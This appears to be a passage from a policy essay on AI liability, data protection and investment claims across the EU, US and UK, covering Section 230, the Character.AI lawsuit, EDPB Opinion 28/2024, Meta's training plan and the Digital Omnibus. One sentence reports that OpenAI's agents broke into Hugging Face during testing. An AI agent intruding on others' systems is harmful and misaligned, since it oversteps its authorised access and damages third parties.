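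### What the new directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and lost private data. The woman with the pump could recover lost earnings because they follow from her injury, but a customer whose AI agent makes bad investments could not recover the losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

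The directive also doesn't cover someone who is refused a loan because of a biased program. She has to rely on national fault rules or the EU's discrimination laws, which already move the burden of proof to the defendant once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. So the gap is probably widest for financial losses, damage to reputation, and harm to companies.

Recent incidents have drawn attention to that last group. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in the summer of 2026. A company like Hugging Face cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. If the developer was only testing the model, it may not have placed a product on the market either. A victim could still sue under a country's general law, and after such an incident a developer would find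 it harder to argue that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into somebody else's computers.

Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for the liability rules to return in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger and wanted a law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had said much the same about autonomous agents.

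The AI Act may reduce the number of accidents, but it does not compensate the people injured in them. The European Commission said so in 2022. According to Soares, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, still makes the same objection. A regulator may fine the supplier of the pump's software, but the woman receives none of the money. Her lawyer could use the breach as evidence in court, but that does not make the Act a liability law.

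A July 2025 study for the European Parliament found that neither directive fully addressed the risks of high-risk AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, it recommended a separate strict liability regime. This would help a rejected borrower more than the 2022 proposal would have, because she would not have to prove carelessness. Governments would also find it harder to accept, and they had already refused the milder 2022 proposal.

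### American chatbots and Section 230

In the United States the argument has centred on chatbots. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 says that an online service provider cannot be treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a doctor on a forum, the doctor can sue the user but generally not the forum.

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker has a much weaker claim to Section 230's protection. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A developer could argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. But during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content that AI generates. His remark does not bind any court and the question remains open, but a careful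 lawyer would not rely on the protection for text that a model composed.

Using Section 230 is also awkward for companies defending copyright cases, because a developer would have to argue that the content came from somebody else. Google's witness told the House of Lords that AI systems aim to produce wholly new content. A company might make both arguments about different outputs, such as an original poem and a passage copied from a website, but it could hardly make both about the same sentence.

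Megan Garcia's lawsuit tested whether a chatbot is a product. Her son Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed. Character Technologies asked for a dismissal mainly on the grounds that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech, and did not invoke Section 230.

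In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the character expressed. The Court of Justice had drawn a somewhat similar line in the horseradish case. The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because design choices determine much of what it says.

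Garcia, other families and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard her case and no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, including those in California, where the parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025. As with Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, the money may have mattered a great deal to the claimants, but the settlement barely changed the law.

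Courts have sometimes reached a clear answer under existing law. After ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. The ruling supports the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law can deal with AI, although people who want more protection from chatbots may dislike the result.

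Members of Congress have proposed to settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, as Garcia's lawyers had asked the judge to do. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated another draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. With a federal definition, claimants would not have to argue in every state that a chatbot is a product. They would still have to prove that a conversation caused a death, which is often harder.

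### Different states, different laws

American companies also complain that they cannot keep up with state AI legislation. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Supporters of a federal override, which would stop states from enforcing some or all of these laws, cite the total as evidence of confusion.

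The total exaggerates the problem. Curl and Rozenshtein object that the label "AI legislation" covers subjects as different as fake videos, biased decisions and rogue systems. A company that sells hiring software can ignore a state's law on fake election videos, but it needs to know that Colorado passed a law requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination, that Illinois has a statute on AI in hiring, and that Virginia's governor vetoed a bill like Colorado's. Colorado then delayed its law until at least June 2026, so in March nobody yet knew how it would work in practice.

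The rules in each of these states might be quite clear, but they differ, which makes compliance more expensive for the company. Manufacturers already deal with this, because product liability law has always varied between states and car makers sell in all of them. A single federal rule would lower the cost for AI companies, and a strict rule would lower it as much as a lenient one. Overriding the state laws without a federal rule to replace them would also lower it, but would leave injured people with whatever general law remained.

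In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The same order led to the FTC's proposal aimed at Colorado. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that federal law or the Constitution already forbids that law. In effect, the administration is asking courts to find in existing law an override that the Senate declined to enact in July.

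European officials used similar complaints about fragmentation to argue for giving victims more help in every country, while people in the United States mostly use such complaints to argue for removing rules.

### Britain's legal statement

British lawyers have tried to reduce the doubt without changing the law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, suggested in a draft statement that there is less uncertainty than people think. It starts from the principle that AI has no legal personality and so cannot be sued or own anything, which means a person or a company has to be responsible. This weakens the argument that a learning system can break the chain of causation by acting on its own, though a claimant still has to show that somebody's carelessness caused the harm.

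Statements like this can influence the courts. In November 2019 the taskforce published one on cryptoassets such as bitcoin, which concluded that they could be property even though they are neither physical objects nor rights against another person. The statement was not law, but within weeks a High Court judge adopted its reasoning in a case about a ransom paid in bitcoin. Parliament confirmed in a 2025 Act that an asset can be property without fitting either of these traditional categories.

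The taskforce has an interest in finding English law clear, because it wants international businesses to use it. Its reasoning can still be checked against the cases, as the judge did with bitcoin. Liability for AI is harder to clarify in a statement, because whether bitcoin is property was mostly a question of principle, while many AI injury claims depend on evidence. Only Parliament or a court can settle whether the Consumer Protection Act covers a downloaded app.

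A statement cannot give the woman her pump's records either, but under English procedure she can ask a court to order disclosure, sometimes before she sues. People who lose personal injury claims also usually do not have to pay the other side's costs. She would still need a lawyer and an expert willing to take on a technical case that might fail.

Parliament has spared victims most of this trouble for one kind of AI. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The victim does not have to find the fault in the software, because the Act leaves that to the insurer, which has engineers and lawyers.

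## Is data protection law unclear about AI training?

People who call European data protection law unclear about AI training may have different questions in mind. They may be unsure whether a company can train a model on people's public posts without asking them, whether the model itself contains personal data, or what happens to a model whose developer broke the law while training it. The law is much more settled on some of these questions than on others.

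Data protection regulators can interpret the law before anyone sues, whereas authors and injured patients have mostly had to wait for a court. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 4 September 2024 it put all of these questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common readings of the GDPR. The Irish officials noted that the national regulators had no shared position. The EDPB replied about fifteen weeks later with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). By comparison, American courts took more than six years over Westlaw's headnotes. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and the EDPB did not rule on any particular company in it.

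### Training on public posts

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on public Facebook comments that a woman in Lyon wrote about her football club in 2012. The comments are personal data because they appear under her name. The GDPR does not mention AI training, so the developer will usually rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis.

The EDPB confirmed that developers may use this ground and set out how to apply it. Building a chatbot to assist users can count as a legitimate interest, but a vague hope of using the data someday would not. The developer also has to consider whether it could build the chatbot with less personal data. In the balancing test, a regulator may ask whether the woman has any relationship with the developer and what privacy settings the site offered, because both affect whether she could have expected this use.

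If a Facebook user made her comments public, that counts against her. But she may have named a friend who has never used Facebook and does not know the comment exists. The same training run could therefore be easier to justify for her data than for his.

If the balance goes against the developer, it may add safeguards to change the result, but these have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires. For example, people have a right to object to the use of their data, but a company may refuse if it has compelling grounds. A developer that lets anyone opt out without giving a reason therefore goes beyond the legal requirement. It could also skip websites that block crawlers, or wait between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object.

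Before December 2024, it was debatable whether legitimate interests could justify training at all. In July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled that Meta could not rely on this ground to show people personalised advertising without their consent. The Austrian privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argued that the same should apply to training. The regulators disagreed, accepting that legitimate interests can justify training in principle, but a developer still has to pass the test on its own facts.

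### Sensitive data

A developer needs a specific exception as well as a legal ground to use sensitive information, such as data about somebody's health or religion. One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", but an EDPB taskforce on ChatGPT wrote in May 2024 that information does not qualify just because it is publicly accessible.

The Court of Justice went further in the Meta case. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole batch, even if only one item is sensitive. If one web page in 10,000 reveals somebody's health or politics, the chance that a collection of 100,000 pages contains no such page is about 1 in 22,000, and language models learn from billions of pages. On a strict reading, almost every developer that trains on European web pages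 breaks the law unless an exception applies.

Regulators have still let large models stay on the market. Opinion 28/2024 did not analyse the rules on sensitive data, although they are probably the biggest legal obstacle to training on web data. The doubt here is mostly about whether anyone will enforce an unfavourable rule, though a developer could reasonably call the law unclear.

### Whether a model contains personal data

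Data protection regulators have to decide whether a model contains personal data, a question similar to the one judges in London and Munich faced in copyright cases, where they had to decide whether a model stores the works it learned from. If a model does contain personal data, a company that downloads it and runs it on its own computers is processing that data. The company needs a legal ground, and the people the data describes may ask for access or deletion. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, though it still applies to any personal data users type in.

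Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, because they hold fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them. Five months later, however, the European Data Protection Board wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that people can sometimes extract that data. It also thought some models could never count as anonymous, such as one trained on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

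For any other model, the developer has to show that two risks are "insignificant" for every person whose data it used: that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain personal data through prompts, even by accident. If researchers recovered fifty phone numbers from a model trained on posts by ten million people, the model would fail this test because the risk to those fifty people was not insignificant, even though the average risk was only 1 in 200,000.

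The board did not say what probability counts as insignificant, and it left regulators to judge each developer's tests. Regulators must also consider the technology available, so a model that seemed anonymous in 2024 might not be in 2026 if researchers find better ways to extract data. Still, a careful lawyer would advise the developer of a large language model to assume that the model contains some personal data.

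### Models trained unlawfully

The GDPR lets regulators fine companies and stop them from using data, but it has no rule about models built from data that a company should not have used. The EDPB distinguished three cases. Suppose a developer copies profiles from a dating site without a valid ground and trains a model on them:

- If the model still contains personal data and the developer runs it, the regulator has to decide how far the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful. That depends partly on whether training and use serve separate purposes.
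- If an insurer then deploys the model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. Riskier uses call for a more thorough check.
- If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anybody uses it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not carry over.

The last answer seems lenient, because a developer could collect data unlawfully, risk a fine and keep the model. But anonymity is hard to prove, and the board also wrote that a regulator could order a company to delete its dataset or even the model where proportionate.

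European regulators have little experience of applying data protection law to AI training. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August, and made that promise permanent on the day the regulator sent its questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). So no judge decided what should happen to a model that had already been trained on such posts.

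### Meta's eleven-month wait

Meta told its European users in May 2024 that it would train its models on adults' public posts and photographs from Facebook and Instagram, starting on 26 June. It relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and offered users a form to object. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request and called the delay a setback for European innovation. The regulator had not made a formal decision that Meta could appeal.

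In September Meta, Spotify, Ericsson and dozens of other signatories published an open letter complaining that data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data they could use for training. They asked for quick, clear and consistent decisions that would let developers train on European data, so they wanted permission as well as clarity. About two weeks before the letter, Ireland had asked the EDPB for a common interpretation of the law. The signatories had a point about inconsistency. Meta restarted its plan in Britain that month under almost identical law, while the plan remained paused in the EU. The British regulator said it had not approved the plan but did not stop it.

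When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with AI training in the EU, it said the EDPB's opinion had affirmed that its original approach met its legal obligations. This overstated the opinion, which confirmed only that such an approach could be lawful. Within seven months, Meta had gone from calling the law very uncertain to claiming that the law had supported its position all along. In July 2025, it cited legal uncertainty again when it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

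On 21 May the Irish regulator listed the changes Meta had made to the plan since 2024, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more time to object, and better measures to remove identifying details from the data. The regulator did not formally approve the plan, and it told Meta to report in October on how well the measures worked.

The consumer organisation for North Rhine-Westphalia had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against Meta. The judges refused on 23 May. They thought Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. They also gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. They accepted that the data would include information about children and sensitive information about third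 parties, but did not think the ban on processing such information prevented Meta from going ahead at this stage. Hamburg's commissioner, who had been considering an urgent ban, decided against it. Meta began training on 27 May.

The ruling is weaker support for Meta than it looks. The judges decided in summary proceedings, which allow only a brief examination of the facts, and no other court has to follow their decision. Their conclusion on sensitive data is hard to reconcile with what the Court of Justice said about batches that mix sensitive and other data. Only the Court of Justice can settle that point for the whole EU.

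### Undecided or decided case by case

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB general questions and got some general answers and some instructions to look at the facts. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird concluded that "we are partway there", writing that organisations appreciated the confirmation about legitimate interests but had hoped to move from theory to practical solutions.

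In June 2024 regulators had not agreed whether legitimate interests could cover training. In December they agreed that it could, if the developer passed a balancing test. The complaint that the law was unclear therefore meant something different in 2025 from what it had meant a year earlier. A company may still be unsure whether it would pass the test, but any standard leaves that kind of doubt, and companies apply the same test to fraud detection and direct marketing.

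The text of the GDPR did not change between June 2024 and May 2025, but Meta's AI training plan did, and regulators that had objected to the first version allowed the second. Meta and the regulators spent some of those eleven months finding out what the law was and some negotiating better terms for users. A small company would find this harder, since it probably can't spend months discussing its objection form with a regulator.

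The other questions are less settled. The regulators agree on the test for whether a model is anonymous, but not on how to measure anonymity. It is unclear how severely they would treat a model trained unlawfully. The law on sensitive data is either unsettled or unfavourable to developers.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Another part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Three of the proposed GDPR changes matter for AI training.

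A new Article 88c would have said that developers may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The Commission kept the balancing test and added safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

A second change would have created an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets. Developers would have had to try to avoid collecting such data and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, they would have had to keep the data out of the model's answers.

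The third would have changed the definition of personal data. Information would not have counted as personal for a company that could not identify the person it described, even if another company could. This matters for pseudonymised data, where somebody has replaced names with codes and kept the key. If a hospital sold coded patient records to an AI developer that had no means of identifying the patients, the GDPR would not have applied to the developer's use of the records.

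The Commission presented these amendments as "clarification and simplification, whilst preserving the same level of data protection", in the words of Recital 27 as reproduced in a February compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026). This description also affected the procedure. According to noyb's *AI*, published in October 2026, the Commission used a fast track and did not assess the effect on fundamental rights, which is easier to defend if the amendments change nothing important.

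Industry agreed that the changes were modest but wanted more. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomed the proposal for dealing with "uncertainty around pseudonymisation" and called the rest "largely an administrative clean-up". Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that trade unions, consumer groups and civil society organisations called the proposal the biggest step backwards for digital rights in the EU's history. Both descriptions suited the groups using them, because industry could ask for more on the grounds that the changes were small, while opponents could mobilise people more easily against an enormous change.

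### Restating the law or changing it

A clarification should restate how regulators and courts already interpret the law. If the new wording permits something they now forbid, it changes the substance of the law, even if the recital describes it as a clarification.

On legitimate interests, the Commission's draft mostly passes this test. The regulators had already accepted this legal ground in Opinion 28/2024. IAPP's slides, *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, report that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need to add it to the GDPR. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the same two bodies supported adding it if the law included safeguards. These accounts are compatible, because a regulator who thinks a clause repeats existing law may find it both unnecessary and harmless.

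Noyb, by contrast, reads the version of the clause that EU governments approved in October 2026, now numbered Article 88bis, as an automatic assumption that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights. It objects that this would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats and posts they wrote decades ago. Schrems called the clause "digital expropriation". He thinks it would mostly help Google, Meta and Microsoft, which already hold the data.

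Cornelißen thinks the balancing test survives, because the clause refers to the provision on legitimate interests, which includes the test. This seems the better reading. Even today, the people noyb mentions are protected from processing based on legitimate interests only if the balance favours them. But noyb's worry has some basis, because a regulator that wanted to stop a developer would have to explain why people's rights outweigh an interest that legislators had singled out for approval. The clause could therefore make the test more favourable to developers in practice without formally changing it.

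Governments also weakened the safeguards by replacing the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object with a reference to the existing right, under which a company can refuse some objections. Noyb points out that the existing right would apply anyway. Under Opinion 28/2024, an unconditional opt-out is one of the extra measures that can tip the balance in a developer's favour. A developer might argue that it no longer needs to offer one.

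Critics also object that the GDPR is meant to be neutral about technology. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia made this argument. A bank that scores its customers with a spreadsheet has to justify this under the general rule, and it is hard to see why using AI should make that easier. If the clause only restates the law, the bank gains nothing by switching to AI, but the clause then has very little effect.

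Defenders of codifying the ground include CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies and regulators. Its *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that codification "removes significant legal uncertainty that has hindered European AI development". A statute does bind courts, unlike an EDPB opinion. But the gain is smaller than CERRE suggests, because Meta started training under the old text and developers would still have to pass a balancing test whose result they can't be sure of. A German court would also have an easier task if the clause had one agreed meaning, but it already has two. The lawyer Lokke Moerel, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, thinks the Commission's proposals on AI training "create more issues than they simplify".

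The exception for sensitive data is harder to describe as a clarification, because it would permit training on mixed batches that the Court of Justice's wording seems to forbid. As Cornelißen describes it, the governments' version covers only sensitive data that get into the training set incidentally. Companies must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. These conditions are sensible and resemble what careful developers already do. But a rule that legalizes a common and probably unlawful practice changes the law, even if regulators had tolerated the practice. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* similarly finds that Article 88c "clarifies, but it does not transform", while the exception for sensitive data raises more fundamental questions.

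The Commission's definition of personal data had stronger precedent than its critics sometimes acknowledged. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot trace them to individuals. The court rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that they always are, so on this point the regulators' reading was not the best guide to the law.

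But the Commission went further than the court, which had indicated that data count as personal when somebody makes them available to a recipient with the means to identify people. The AI developer might, for example, pass the hospital's records to a pharmacy chain that can match prescription dates to its own customers. Under the Commission's draft, the records would not have become personal for the developer just because the pharmacy might be able to identify the patients. White quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the current Supervisor, as saying the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

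Governments rejected the new definition and dealt with coded data in a separate article. The EDPB would explain good practice in pseudonymisation and anonymisation. Cornelißen explains that the records would not be personal data for a developer who cannot identify the patients, but that passing them to the pharmacy would again count as processing personal data. This is close to the court's ruling, so governments seem to have turned a substantive change back into something like a clarification.

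| Matter | Current reading | Commission, November 2025 | EU governments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on legitimate interests | Allowed if the developer passes the balancing test | Restates this and adds an unconditional right to object | Probably restates this, with only the existing right to object |
| Stray sensitive data in a training set | Forbidden without an exception, on the Court of Justice's wording | Permits it on conditions | Permits it on conditions |
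| Coded data held by a company that cannot trace them | Not always personal, but personal if the company passes them to somebody who can | Not personal, even if a later recipient could trace them | Close to the current reading |
| Whether a model contains personal data | Decided case by case | No direct answer | Asks the EDPB for guidance on anonymisation |

### Where the proposal stands

Supporters of the clause on legitimate interests call it a clarification, but member states opposed it in their second compromise text, dated 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's headline was *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found that the text of 21 May also left out the clause, along with the new definition of personal data.

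In July, Ireland took over the presidency of the Council, where the governments negotiate. By September, a leaked Irish draft had restored the clause, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a protest by ETUCE, which represents Europe's teaching unions. Noyb notes that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Irish ministers say the aim is to lower compliance costs and increase innovation.

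Governments agreed on their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl. Stroebele Romero reports that Germany had pushed hardest for looser rules and had held up an earlier vote to propose exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Its vote against the position was therefore not a defence of privacy. Spain had wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real people's data.

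The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and negotiations with governments cannot start until it does. A draft report from June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Of Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda". By early October they had more than 1,500 amendments to consider.

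Parliament planned to vote on its position in February 2027. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the talks had been paused because of a split within the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, to which Salla belongs.

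## Does legal uncertainty hold back AI investment?

The campaigns for a British copyright exception, an EU liability directive and a new GDPR clause all relied on the claim that doubt about the law discourages companies from investing in AI or using it. The claim is plausible, because a company that might lose a lawsuit has a reason to put its money elsewhere. But most of the evidence is surveys and forecasts, and people with an interest in the answer paid for many of them.

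### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how much companies would have invested under a different law, so researchers have to ask the companies, compare countries or make assumptions. They also have to separate two effects of a new copyright exception, which would both end doubt about the rule and make it more favourable to developers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies would invest £5bn a year in British AI if a statute clearly let them train on unlicensed works, and £3bn if a statute clearly required licences. They now consider the two readings of the law equally likely. If doubt did not affect investment, they would invest about £4bn, halfway between. They in fact invest £3.6bn, so doubt reduces investment by £0.4bn a year. A permissive statute would raise investment by £1.4bn, but £1bn of that would come from the more favourable rule. A statute requiring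 licences would also end the doubt, but investment would fall by £0.6bn.

In general, let P, R and U be investment under a clearly permissive rule, a clearly restrictive rule and the unsettled one, and let p be the chance that companies give to the permissive reading. Then

P − U = [pP + (1 − p)R − U] + (1 − p)(P − R)

The left side is the investment a permissive statute would add. The term in square brackets is the investment lost to legal uncertainty, and the last term is the gain from a more favourable rule. The bracketed term is negative if companies invest more while the law is unsettled than they would on average under the two clear rules, which may happen if copyright owners rarely sue in the meantime.

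Only U is observable. Developers and investors are well placed to guess the other two, but many of them want the exception. A developer can tell a pollster that she will leave Britain if there is no exception, and she loses nothing if she later stays. Even a sincere answer may not show whether she objects to the rule or to not knowing what it is.

Companies also choose a country for its electricity prices, computing power, skilled staff and investors. According to the UK government's impact assessment of March 2026, UK-based companies developed about 11 per cent of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. British copyright law changed little over those years, so it cannot by itself explain the fall. The law may have contributed once models needed far more data and other countries had adopted copyright exceptions.

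### The Europe Economics estimate

CCIA, the technology trade association that lobbied for a commercial exception, paid a consultancy to estimate what Britain would lose without one. Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) puts the loss at $1.1bn to $2.4bn of AI investment in 2025 alone. ("TDM" stands for text and data mining.)

The polling firm JL Partners asked 500 developers, investors and others in the British AI sector how much of the work behind AI investment relies on public data that may be under copyright. The consultants applied the average answer to a forecast of global investment, and assumed that Britain would keep its usual share of the total if it had a copyright exception.

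| Step | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI investment in 2025 | $320bn | A press forecast |
| Part that relies on data that may be under copyright | 67.5% | Average answer in the poll |
| Britain's share of the global total | 2% | Past share, assumed to continue |
| British investment of this kind with an exception | $4.3bn | The three figures above, multiplied |
| Without one, if investment stops growing | $3.2bn | Estimated level in 2024 |
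| Without one, if investment falls | $1.9bn | A 40% fall, taken from the poll |

The $3.2bn figure contains no evidence about how investment responds to copyright law. The consultants assumed that this investment would grow by about 36 per cent with an exception, in line with the world total, and not at all without one. The $1.1bn gap is one year of assumed growth. They used the same method for scientific research, legal and financial analysis, and pharmaceuticals, which added $271m to the loss.

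The $1.9bn figure depends on how people answered a hypothetical question. JL Partners told respondents that without legal protections, companies would risk breaching copyright by training on public data, and asked what share of the work would still take place in Britain. The average answer was about 60 per cent. But Britain already had no copyright exception for commercial training, and investors had still put an estimated $3.2bn into such work there the year before.

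The consultants explained this by arguing that legal uncertainty had helped attract investment. Some companies may have assumed that owners would not sue them, or that ministers would eventually change the law. A formal refusal would disappoint these companies and might encourage owners to go to court. This is plausible, but it means investment would fall because the law had become clearer. At best, the estimate therefore measures the value of a permissive rule, not the investment lost to uncertainty.

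Britain adopted no exception in 2025, so the actual figures for that year could test the forecast. But ministers did not rule one out that year, so good figures might only mean that companies still hoped for one.

Meta cited the estimate to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which then compared the wrong numbers. The committee gave total AI investment as $6.4bn with an exception and $1.9bn to $3.2bn without one, which would mean Britain lost at least half. The $6.4bn covers all AI investment, but the lower figures cover only the part that depends on copyright. On the consultants' figures, the total would fall to between $4.0bn and $5.3bn without an exception, a loss of 17 to 38 per cent. CCIA (2025) made the correct comparison when it announced the research, giving £3.2bn a year with an exception and £1.4bn to £2.4bn without one.

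The committee gave the estimate little weight anyway, because the consultants had looked only at investment and left out any loss to the creative industries. That omission is a good reason not to base policy on the estimate alone, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong. The committee concluded that there was "only limited evidence" that weaker copyright would significantly expand the British AI sector.

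Publishers' organisations paid another consultancy, Oliver & Ohlbaum, to criticise this and two other industry studies. In CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), Matthew Sinclair replied that Europe Economics had not ignored obstacles such as energy costs, because existing investment already reflects them. That answers only part of the criticism, because energy costs also limit future growth, and Europe Economics assumed that Britain would keep pace with the world once it had a copyright exception. Sinclair also wrote that if Britain resolved the uncertainty but ended up with a less supportive regime than its competitors, this would affect where companies chose to work, so he too expects a clear but strict rule to deter them.

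In *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025), CCIA had asked for "apples to apples" comparisons of costs and benefits. For the cost of uncertainty, that would mean comparing the present law with a clear rule about as strict as companies now expect the law to be. Europe Economics did not attempt this comparison.

### The British government's assessment

In their impact assessment, officials put no monetary value on any of the four consultation options because the evidence was incomplete and changing quickly. They were not aware of anyone training a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) in a UK data centre. Companies such as Google DeepMind develop these models in Britain but train them abroad.

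Britain therefore has little or no frontier training to lose. A stricter or looser rule would matter more to companies that fine-tune existing models or build narrower ones, and officials said they needed better evidence about those companies. They also noted that the British AI sector contributed about £12bn to the economy in 2024, more than double its 2023 figure, while copyright law stayed the same.

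Officials wrote that existing evidence suggests current law "effectively prohibits" training foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products build on) in Britain. That describes unfavourable law, whereas in 2024 ministers had blamed the absence of such training on legal uncertainty.

Officials found that businesses that only use AI face legal risks beyond copyright. They drew on surveys by the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and on research by Tech Nation, an organisation that supports start-ups, and ACT, the association of small software firms. They also cited research funded by Microsoft. Public First's *Why text and data mining matters for Britain's businesses* combines a survey of 1,000 companies with an economic model of four possible copyright policies.

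| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ONS | Businesses of all kinds | About 3% called regulation a barrier to adopting AI, and about 1% named copyright risk |
| DSIT | Businesses | 28% said that regulation, including data protection, prevented them from adopting AI |
| Public First | The 19% of businesses that already mine text and data | 39% called legal risk of any kind a barrier to using more AI |
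| Tech Nation | British AI start-ups | About a third were considering a move abroad; more than 25% cited funding or a larger market, and more than 10% regulation |
| ACT | Small technology firms in the EU and UK | Nearly 60% reported launch delays, and over a third removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation |
| JL Partners, for CCIA | 500 people in the British AI sector | 66% said projects would have to move abroad if other countries protected text and data mining and Britain did not |

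The percentages are higher where the question covers more than copyright, or where the respondents work closer to AI development. The ONS figure is low partly because only a quarter of British businesses use AI at all, and more of those buy ready-made software than develop their own. It shows that copyright holds back few users, but almost nothing about companies that train models. DSIT found that the main barriers were having no identified need for AI and too few skills. None of these figures shows whether the companies found the law unclear or merely strict.

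Public First's results suggest that legal uncertainty has not stopped most of the activity Microsoft wants to protect. It estimates that around a million British businesses already mine text and data, although Britain has no copyright exception for commercial mining. Some presumably have licences or analyse their own records, but 74 per cent said access to external data was essential. Sinclair summarises the result of Public First's model as a 43 per cent loss in GDP contribution. The model runs to 2035, so its forecast cannot be tested for years.

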